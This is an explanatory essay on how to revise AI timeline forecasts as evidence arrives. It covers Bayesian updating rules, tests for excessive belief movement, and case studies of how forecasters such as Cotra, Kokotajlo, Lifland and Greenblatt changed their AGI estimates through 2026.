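The sceptic's planned revisions for the television test had to balance in the same way. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, holds for both probabilities and means. For example, the sceptic's belief in a lasting limit would drop from 40% to 12% (0.02/0.17) if the barrier fell and rise to 46% if it held, and the weighted average is still 40% (0.17 × 12% + 0.83 × 46%). The rule need not hold for medians, so forecasters should check their revisions with probabilities or means.

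### Why a fall moves the forecast more than a quiet year

The first fall would move the mean by 9.4 years, and the first quiet year would move it by 1.9. Weighted by their probabilities, the two moves must cancel out. A quiet year is about five times as likely as a fall, so a fall must move the mean about five times as far. If a barrier had an 80% chance of falling this year, a quiet year would be less likely than a fall and would cause the larger revision.

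People tend to get the sizes of both revisions wrong. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals about which of two equally likely states was true. People overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to signals that were right at least two-thirds of the time.

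In the running example, a quiet year has a likelihood ratio of 1.27, the same as a signal that is right 56% of the time. A fall has a ratio of 5 in favour of a removable obstacle, the same as a signal that is right 83% of the time. By the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, people would treat the 1.27 as 1.34 and the 5 as about 3.5. They would therefore update slightly too much after one quiet year and too little after a fall.

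Nobody ran this experiment on AI forecasters, and its signals were abstract. But Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in sports betting and in options on the American stock market, with real money at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little close to the end. Participants in the experiment also gave too little weight to how many signals they saw. Ten quiet years multiply the odds of a lasting limit by more than ten, which would raise the forecaster's probability of one from 40% to 88%. A forecaster who updates by intuition could overreact to each year's news and still end up below 88%.

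### Searching an empty desk

In the table, the longer a barrier has held, the less likely it is to fall in the next year. Many people have the opposite intuition, that after so many failures success must be close, and under some conditions they are right.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds them empty. They asked the students how likely the letter then was to be in the desk at all, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer.

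One student found a simple solution, which was to treat the remaining 20% as two more drawers that the searcher cannot open, since an 80% chance spread over eight drawers is 10% for each. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After the searcher finds four empty, six are left, and four of those are in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 8/10 to 4/6, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/6.

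The result depends on the searcher never opening the same drawer twice. A forgetful searcher who picks one of the eight drawers at random each time gets different figures.

| Failed tries | In the desk (each drawer once) | In the next drawer (each drawer once) | In the desk (forgetful searcher) | Found on the next try (forgetful searcher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 78% | 9.7% |
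| 4 | 67% | 17% | 70% | 8.8% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% | 61% | 7.6% |

Each failure raises the careful searcher's chance of finding the letter on the next try but lowers the chance of ever finding it. This assumes that the number of places is fixed, the letter is equally likely to be in each, looking in the right place always finds it, and the searcher never looks in the same place twice. For the forgetful searcher, a failure doesn't rule out any place and only makes it more likely that the letter is elsewhere, so both chances fall.

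The running example works like the forgetful search. A failed year rules out none of the possible solutions, so its only effect is to make a lasting limit more likely. If developers instead tried one method a year from a complete list of eight, with an 80% chance that exactly one would work, the careful searcher's figures would apply. After seven failures, the eighth method would have a one in three chance of working.

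AI research usually lies between the two. A failed experiment rules out only one version of a method at one scale, and the method may work later with more computing power, as neural networks did. Researchers also keep coming up with new approaches. A forecaster who argues that a solution must be near because so many approaches have failed is assuming that few untried ones remain, and should be able to name them.

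People find this hard. None of the 61 students in the main study gave the right numbers, and only 12 got both directions right. When Falk and colleagues drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 people answered correctly, but all 54 then failed an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running for the night.

### When the yearly chance is unknown

The running example has only two possible yearly chances, 5% and 25%. A forecaster who can't narrow the possibilities to two can use a method that Tom Davidson developed in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and estimates the chance for the next year:

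chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n / v)

Here 1/N is the chance the forecaster gave to the first year, *n* is the number of failed years since then, and *v* measures how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. The formula treats the forecaster as having already seen *v* successes in *v* × N trials, which gives the first estimate of 1/N. After *n* more failures, the estimate becomes *v* / (*v* × N + *n*), and dividing the top and bottom by *v* gives the formula. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of *v* with a first estimate of 1/100, which a hundred failures lower to 1/200 when *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 when *v* is 10.

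Laplace's formula is the case where N is 2 and *v* is 1. If each year of a research project counts as one trial, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which is far too optimistic for something as hard as AGI. Davidson therefore set the first-year chance by looking at other ambitious technologies and mathematical problems.

For the barrier in the running example, the first-year chance is 17%, so N is 5.88. With *v* at 2, the chance after one, two and three quiet years is 15.7%, 14.5% and 13.5%, almost the same as in the first table. With *v* at 1, it falls faster, to 14.5%, 12.7% and 11.3%. The running example and the formula with *v* at 2 differ noticeably only after a long wait. After fifty quiet years, the running example still gives 5%, because the forecaster assumed that even a lasting limit has that chance, while the formula gives 3.2% and keeps falling.

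Research, however, is not a series of equal trials. Effort changes from year to year, and some steps have to come before others. Davidson handles uneven effort by counting effort instead of years. In one of his definitions, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system. A year in which that amount triples contains about 110 trials, while a year in which it grows by 10% contains about ten. A barrier that holds through the year of faster growth has therefore been tested much more heavily.

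Davidson compared his method with models in which developers must complete several stages in order. In those models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, the two approaches agreed to within a factor of two, though he calls the argument inconclusive. This agreement is less reassuring for forecasts about a single barrier, because most AI barriers have only a few years of history, and the approaches disagree most in those early years. If passing a test clearly requires several unfinished steps, the forecaster should give the first years a lower chance than Davidson's formula does.

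The method also takes into account only whether success has come. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, which he meant as a starting point to combine with evidence about what AI can do. An estimate for a barrier is likewise a starting point. Rising test scores, a new method or a large investment should change it, but the formula can't account for the first two.

Whichever method forecasters use, they have to revise the weights on their hypotheses as well as the forecast. Open Philanthropy's report explains this with a button that, depending on a coin toss, makes a sound on either 80% or 1% of presses. One silent press should lower the probability of the 80% setting from 50% to 17%. In the running example, a forecaster who never revised the 40% weight would put the chance of the barrier falling at 17% each year. Multiplying the yearly 83% chances of standing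 gives the barrier only a 2% chance of lasting twenty years. But the forecaster's two hypotheses together give it a chance of nearly 15%, so the unrevised forecasts contradict the forecaster's own beliefs.

### When a forecast drifts in one direction

In the first table, the chance of reaching the milestone by year 9 falls from 55% to 46%, then 35%, then 24%. If the barrier keeps holding, the chance will fall to 12% after the fourth year and zero after the fifth, because too little time will be left for the remaining work. The forecaster can predict this decline. Some people consider a predictable decline a mistake, because they think anyone who expects to lower a forecast next year should lower it now.

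That would be a mistake here. The forecaster has an 83% chance of lowering the figure by 9 points and a 17% chance of raising it by 45 points, to 100%. These changes cancel out on average, which is all that conservation of expected evidence requires. Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives a similar example in the other direction. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe unless researchers first learn to control AI should become slightly more worried each year without a solution, and far less worried if one appears.

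Forecasts normally drift when a question has a deadline, and they can drift without one. A forecaster who gives an outcome 80% expects most of the later evidence to favour it. The forecast will usually rise gradually towards 100%, with an occasional sharp fall. A steady series of small revisions therefore doesn't show that the forecaster was slow to learn.

Steady drift in a forecast is an error when no possible move in the other direction balances it. Readers can check for this by asking the forecaster what would have moved the figure the other way, how far, and with what probability. If the forecaster can name only one event that would raise the figure, by 10 points with a yearly chance of 10%, and lowers it by 5 points every year the event doesn't happen, the expected change is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5, or −3.5 points a year. The forecaster therefore already believes in a lower figure than the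 one published.

The same rule limits how much more confident people can expect to become. If a probability has more than a 50% chance of doubling, it is too low today, because a 50% chance of doubling would justify the current figure even if the probability otherwise fell to zero. A forecaster who puts the milestone at 5% by 2035 can therefore expect at most a 25% chance of ever raising that to 20%.

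Forecasters often break this limit when they can predict a result but haven't considered how it would change their forecast. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 70% chance of passing a test by 2028 and knows that a pass would bring their forecast for the milestone by 2035 to 60%. Today's forecast must be at least 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. If they now say 25%, then either the 70% or the 60% is too high, or the 25% is too low. They can work out which before the test. But if AI passes and 60% still seems right, they should say 60% and admit that the earlier figure was wrong, because keeping the forecast low to look consistent would be a second error.

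It takes a long record to tell whether a forecaster updates too slowly. If the events they first gave 60% happened 80% of the time, and their later forecasts for the same events were well calibrated, their early forecasts were underconfident. A steady rise in one forecast isn't enough to show slow updating, because the forecaster may have received a run of favourable evidence.

### A test for too much movement

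Repeated reversals are more suspicious than drift. A rational forecast of 20% has at most a two in three chance of ever reaching 30%, and a forecast of 30% has at most a seven in eight chance of dropping back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.5%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, turned this idea into a general test. It compares two quantities:

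movement = sum of (new probability − old probability)²

uncertainty = probability × (1 − probability)

Uncertainty is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster's expected movement over any period equals the expected drop in uncertainty.

In the first year of the running example, the two sides agree. The chance of the milestone by year 9 starts at 54.8%, then drops to 45.6% if the barrier holds or rises to 100% if it falls.

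- Expected movement: 0.83 × 0.092² + 0.17 × 0.452² = 0.042
- Uncertainty at the start: 0.548 × 0.452 = 0.248
- Expected uncertainty after a year: 0.83 × (0.456 × 0.544) + 0.17 × 0 = 0.206
- Expected drop in uncertainty: 0.248 − 0.206 = 0.042

No uncertainty is left once a question is resolved, so the total movement expected in a forecast by then equals its uncertainty at the start. For a forecast that starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Suppose a forecaster switches between 50% and 70% every month as each new AI model impresses or disappoints. Each switch adds 0.2², or 0.04, which comes to 0.48 over a year. That is nearly twice the movement expected by the time the question is resolved, yet the forecaster is back at 50% and no more certain than before.

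A single forecast has to move a lot before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecast starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is about 1.31. The monthly switcher would take 33 months to reach 1.31. Pooling many questions gives a much stronger test. In a tournament where over three thousand people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more on average than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others.

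Passing the test doesn't show that a forecast is good, because someone who ignores all the evidence passes it, as does someone who reacts consistently to the wrong evidence. The test also can't detect too little movement in a single forecast, because a rational forecast may move only in tiny steps.

The main difficulty with AI timelines is that many forecasters publish only a date. Even a mean date that jumps back and forth by ten years proves nothing by itself, because small changes in a tiny chance of arrival thousands of years away can move the mean a long way. Augenblick and Rabin show that the test works for means only if the forecaster also gives the variance, a measure of how widely the dates are spread. A simpler solution is to publish the probability that the milestone will arrive by a given year and to use the same year in every revision.

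### When the result is mixed

In many years, AI makes progress on a barrier without overcoming it. The forecaster can prepare for this by dividing "holds" into several results and giving each a probability under both beliefs. Suppose the sceptic's television test also has an easier version with ten-minute episodes, and AI has not yet passed either version.

| Result in the first year | Chance if a lasting limit | Chance if a removable obstacle | Overall chance | Belief in a lasting limit afterwards | Mean arrival |
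|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the full test | 5% | 25% | 17% | 12% | Year 5 |
| AI passes only the easier version | 15% | 45% | 33% | 18% | Year 11.9 |
| AI passes neither | 80% | 30% | 50% | 64% | Year 19.2 |

The barrier holds in both of the last two rows, but passing the easier version brings the mean forward by two and a half years, while passing neither delays it by almost five. A forecaster who recorded only that the barrier held would move to year 16.3 in both cases. Also recording the result on the easier version makes the revision more accurate, provided that the forecaster chose that version and its probabilities beforehand. It doesn't make the original forecast more optimistic or pessimistic, because the three arrival dates still average to year 14.4.

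Slow improvement may fit neither hypothesis. If scores rise from 20% to 28% to 36% in successive years and the pass mark is 80%, the barrier will take more than five years to fall at that rate. Its chance of falling next year is therefore close to zero, rather than 5% or 25%, and will be much higher later. The forecaster should add a third hypothesis, in which steady progress removes the obstacle, and give it its own distribution of dates.

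A bypass changes the timeline but gives little evidence about whether the barrier will last. Suppose that after a quiet first year, developers find a way to do the work without the missing skill, and four years of work remain. The milestone is then due in year 5, while the forecaster's probability that the barrier is a lasting limit stays at 46%. Forecasters usually can't be certain that a bypass will be good enough. If it has a 50% chance of working, and the forecaster would otherwise expect the milestone in year 16.3, the mean arrival date is the average of 5 and 16.3, or about year 10.7.

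When AI passes the test by a method nobody expected, the forecaster has to recheck the estimate of four years of remaining work, because it assumed a certain kind of success. If AI passed the television test only by spending thousands of dollars on each episode, developers also have to make the method cheap. A forecaster who sees an even chance that this will add four years should move the milestone from year 5 to year 7.

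An unexpected method can also mean that only part of the original claim needs revising. If a critic expected language models alone to fail a test and an agent with extra tools passes it, forecasters should change any timeline that depended on the test but largely keep their beliefs about language models alone.

### Other barriers from the same theory

When the same explanation predicted several barriers, the fall of one is evidence about the others. Suppose that, according to one theory, current AI cannot build a lasting model of a situation and will therefore fail to follow a television plot, run a small shop or manage a long software project. A forecaster gives the theory a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each barrier has a 5% chance of falling in any given year, and if it is wrong, 25%. Each barrier therefore has a 15% chance of falling next year.

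AI then passes the television test. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.25, or 1/5, so the belief in the theory falls from 50% to 1/6, about 17%. The chance that the shop barrier falls in the next year rises to:

1/6 × 5% + 5/6 × 25% = 21.7%

The shop barrier therefore becomes somewhat weaker, even though nobody has tested AI in a shop. If the forecaster had expected AI to struggle with the shop only because it cannot handle deliveries, the television result would leave the estimate at 15%.

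Treating all barriers as independent can give absurd results. In one calculation in Open Philanthropy's report, Davidson supposes that AGI requires several separate achievements, that researchers have tried for each since 1956, and that Laplace's formula applies to each. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement was still missing in 2020, and 0.8% if three were. It would still be 0.8% if researchers had already completed 997 of a thousand achievements, because the model doesn't treat those successes as evidence about the last three. Davidson used this to show how strong the assumption of independence is.

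How the AI passed the television test also matters. If it built a lasting model of the plot, the result is strong evidence against the theory. If the dramas were so formulaic that it could guess the answers, the result was about equally likely whether or not the theory was right, so it gives little reason to doubt the other barriers. Revising a forecast gradually makes sense only when the evidence arrives gradually. When a forecaster's whole case for a late date rested on one specific obstacle, *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* accepts that the forecaster should make the full revision as soon as that obstacle falls.

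### Counting one advance once

Suppose a new model passes all three tests in the same month. Applying the ratio of 1/5 three times would give odds of 1 to 125 and reduce belief in the theory to less than 1%, but this is correct only if the three passes are independent evidence. If a single new training technique produced all three, and anyone who knew about the first pass would have expected the other two, the ratio for each later pass is close to 1 and belief in the theory should stay near 17%.

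A practical check is to take the results one at a time and ask how surprising each is given the earlier ones. It helps to keep a log of each revision, with the date, the result, its probable cause and the beliefs it changed. When a new announcement has a cause already in the log, only the part that the earlier entry didn't predict should count as new evidence.

A forecaster can also count the same advance twice. In the running example, the barrier's fall in the first year already moves the milestone to year 5. Subtracting another year because "AI is moving faster than expected" counts the fall again, unless there is other evidence of faster progress. The fall may well shorten the estimate for the remaining work, but then the forecaster needs a reason why the new method makes that work easier.

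Other people's forecasts are another source of double counting. Many commentators may shorten their timelines in the weeks after a famous barrier falls, but they may all be reacting to the same evidence, like the experts who all relied on one rule. A comment on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* recommends that a listener who has given each announcement too much weight undo some of the revisions. Revising further, to where the trend seems to be heading, would make the error worse.

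## How AI forecasters have revised their timelines

Several AI forecasters have published their timelines for years and explained the changes. In 2025 many of them moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them back to earlier ones. A revision that is later reversed may still have been sound, given what the forecaster could have known at the time.

### Cotra and the growth of computing power

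In 2020 Cotra published a forecast known as Biological Anchors, which treated computing power as the main barrier to AGI. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of that year, had taken about 10²³ calculations. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how many calculations training AGI would take, and then worked out when developers could afford them. Her median estimate for the arrival of AGI was shortly after 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

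Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one input. The model projected effective computing power, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency with which training methods use it. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumed growth rates with figures from Epoch AI. (The 2.8 in the table is the assumed total divided by the assumed gain in efficiency.)

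| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods (algorithmic progress) | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing power | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The assumed yearly growth multiplier for efficiency and computing power combined was too low by a factor of three, with efficiency contributing a factor of 2.3 and computing power 1.3. A thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years at the measured rate, compared with 5.4 at the assumed rate. Crox also put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the model's median forecast from 2043 to 2030.

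Cotra had based the efficiency figure mainly on one paper about image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards AGI that way. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

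Using 1.7 would have raised the total only to about 4.7 times a year, so a better reading of that paper would not have fixed the forecast. The avoidable mistake was using too narrow a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values instead of distributions for inputs like this one. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score the 2050 date yet, but the growth rates were wrong regardless of when it does.

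In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. On 5 March, seven weeks after her forecast, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

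Cotra's January forecast was reasonable. Other forecasters then thought horizons were doubling about every 5.5 months, and at that rate five hours becomes 23 hours in a year. Her March forecast is higher than the new data alone would justify. If a horizon of twelve hours in February doubles every four months, it reaches about 68 hours by the end of the year, and reaching 100 hours would require a doubling every 3.3 months. Cotra also relied on evidence from outside METR's tasks, including agents that had written a compiler, a task that would take a person weeks or months. She was probably right to raise her forecast, but the size of the increase depends heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6.

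Cotra also questioned whether very long tasks are a separate barrier. A year-long project consists mostly of smaller jobs that can be divided among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any length, with some copies assigning work to others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough could itself take two months. A forecaster whose barrier is "AI cannot do year-long tasks" should still allow for the possibility that AI completes them by splitting them into shorter ones.

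### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions are the best documented. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they mean AI that equals top human experts. Most dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
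|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland moved his earlier. He had assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates, but began to change his mind in 2022, when AI far exceeded his forecasts on the MATH benchmark and on a broad test of academic knowledge.

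The reasons for the later dates in 2025 were weaker. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 that February and credited the gaps model, but he suspected that events like the slowdown in pretraining had shaped his intuitions. Reasoning models had bypassed that slowdown two months earlier. Lifland moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after early results from a new model. These revisions were therefore due in large part to changes in method, as well as to changes in AI.

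News reports made the shift look larger than it was by comparing new medians of around 2030 with 2027, which had been the most likely single year for some of the scenario's milestones. The old medians were also later than 2027.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reversed direction. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons:

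- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which showed a faster trend.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

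A simple calculation shows which change matters most. The longest 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon was therefore 12 doublings away, or 66 months at 5.5 months each. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months brings this down to 48 months, and cutting the requirement to one year brings it down to 42. So the trend accounts for about three-quarters of the change. (The group's own model expects doublings to speed up, so it gives earlier dates.)

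The four reasons also overlap. The new version of the benchmark and the new models are both part of the case for a shorter doubling time, and Opus 4.6 is also part of the fourth reason. Kokotajlo can count Opus 4.6 twice only if it was more useful than its time horizon implied. There is some evidence that it was, since yearly revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after the agent's release.

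Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events were moving, on average, at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would bring the automated coder in 2028. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mostly on benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted on the measure closest to the forecast, which is how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies.

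The group's August 2026 update left the dates almost unchanged but added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Forecasts from time horizons and revenue gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the starting speedup is very uncertain. The wait would be 33 months if it were 1.2, near the top of what a METR study found, and 13 months if it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

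On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI. The title does not specify whether 2027 is the most likely year or the median.

### Greenblatt and the missing jump

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lengthened his timeline in 2025, although AI progress was faster than usual that year. At the start of the year he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these estimates to 15% and 45% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025).

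He had thought that much larger training runs and more reinforcement learning might produce a jump, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, but GPT-5 and the other new models brought no jump. Much of his 25% had depended on a jump, so he was right to lower it. The change from 25% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 0.53, which means he thought a year without a jump was roughly half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. When a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one release, he replied on the Redwood Research blog that most of the revision came from the rest of the year's evidence.

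Later that year, in a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction that AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners would arrive by early 2027. He also listed what should happen before then if Anthropic was right, so that readers could check the prediction sooner. For example, by March 2026 AI should succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that take a company's own staff a day. He suggested estimating this by halving METR's time horizons. METR's March test of an early Claude Mythos gave a time horizon of at least 16 hours, half of which is about a working day, so AI roughly met that checkpoint. His own trend forecast had predicted a 16-hour horizon at the end of December.

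In 2026 he changed direction, raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had seen AI complete very large software projects when a program could easily check the result and the work needed few new ideas. On such projects, he expected a 50% horizon of years or even decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of hours or days.

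Greenblatt's revisions from 25% to 15% and then to almost 30% are well within what the test for excessive movement allows. The squares of the two changes add up to 0.1² + 0.15², or about 0.03, while the expected total for a forecast that starts at 25% is 0.19 by the time the question is settled. Greenblatt has acknowledged that the figures are rough. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland.

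### Progress without the predicted breakthroughs

In late 2025 many people in the industry believed that AI agents would not do substantial work until researchers solved continual learning, made them a hundred times more reliable or found a new design. In October Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI programmer, said useful agents were a decade away. Two months later he tried the new agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

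The podcast host Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says he knows of no progress in that period on continual learning or the other supposed blockers. He argues that more computing power and reinforcement learning made each step of a task less likely to fail, until agents began to complete whole tasks. The blockers may still matter for AGI, but they did not prevent useful coding agents. Forecasters who had predicted later dates for both because of these blockers had to forecast AGI and coding agents separately.

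Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year. The main evidence against shortening it was AI's poor performance at messy work. In one trial an AI managed a real café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

### Todd's review of his own errors

Todd also scored his own forecasts in his October 2026 review. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of his five formal forecasts had outcomes within the ranges he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

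Todd blames two habits. One was forecasting something halfway between the old rate of progress and the faster rate seen since 2024, which he often did in early 2025 because he could not tell whether the faster rate would last. Time horizons, for instance, double every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. Over the 21 months from roughly March 2025 to the end of 2026, they would grow 8-fold on the old trend and 38-fold on the new one. A forecast halfway between the two in doublings gives 17-fold growth, which is wrong by a factor of more than two whichever trend continues.

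Choosing a figure between the two trends was a defensible response to the uncertainty, at least for a forecaster giving a single figure. The trends differ by a factor of only about 1.6 after six months, which the error in one model's measurement can easily hide, and by 2.4 after a year. A forecaster does better to publish a forecast for each trend, with a probability attached, and to adjust the probabilities as results come in. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025.

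The other habit was extrapolating benchmark scores linearly, as described earlier. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in three months. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 18% two years after the first score. If the odds of solving a problem instead double every three months, the score reaches 25% after one year and 84% after two.

Better information was available for at least one of Todd's misses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people surveyed around the start of 2025 gave a median forecast of 40% for AI's score on FrontierMath at the end of that year. The actual score was 40.7%. Todd's August forecast was lower, even though it was for a date one year later. The same survey underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

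### The panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates than any of these forecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
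- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median superforecaster's date was 2047, three years before the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

The milestone explains only part of the gap. It requires success in every occupation, a limit on cost and agreement among the panelists, all of which take time. But Kokotajlo's median is two decades earlier, even though his definition requires AI to equal top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

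The panel's shorter-term forecasts suggest that many members expected progress to slow sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in autumn 2027. Experts also expected AI to reach only 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and it had nearly done so before the survey closed.

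These answers concern software. A forecaster can consistently expect fast progress in software and slow progress in law or management, which would be a good reason for a late date but does not explain the 2030 answer. A panel that was so quickly shown to have underestimated progress on the easier part of the problem may also have set its dates too late for the rest, as researchers did when they gave 2054 for a Millennium-type problem.

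The panel is revising its forecasts slowly. In the summer of 2025, it first forecast AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Nine months later, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of them had moved by no more than a point. The panelists also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

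### How often and how far good forecasters update

The best evidence on updating comes from political forecasting. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who made forecasts on 481 geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament. They compared how often and by how much each person changed their forecasts with that person's accuracy on other questions.

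People who made small, frequent changes were the most accurate. Their average Brier score, converted to the scale used earlier, was 0.15, compared with 0.22 for people who made large, infrequent changes. Typical participants made two forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points.

Forecasters who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others and improved as they took in news. These findings don't imply that a forecaster should deliberately make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's results with each change 30% smaller, accuracy got worse by up to 4%, while making the changes 20 to 30% larger improved it by only 0.3%. An hour of training, which taught people to start from base rates and combine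 sources, led to smaller changes and better scores.

The median question in the tournament lasted 81 days, while a timeline may take decades to resolve. Starting with a base rate and checking the evidence often should still help, but typical step sizes are less likely to carry over. If a forecast of 25% has ten years to run and the forecaster revises it every quarter, the expected movement of 0.19 is spread over 40 revisions, or about 7 points each. That is an average, and AI evidence tends to arrive unevenly. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as with drug trials, which publish a few highly informative results. The fall of a capability barrier is closer to that kind of evidence than to a daily poll.

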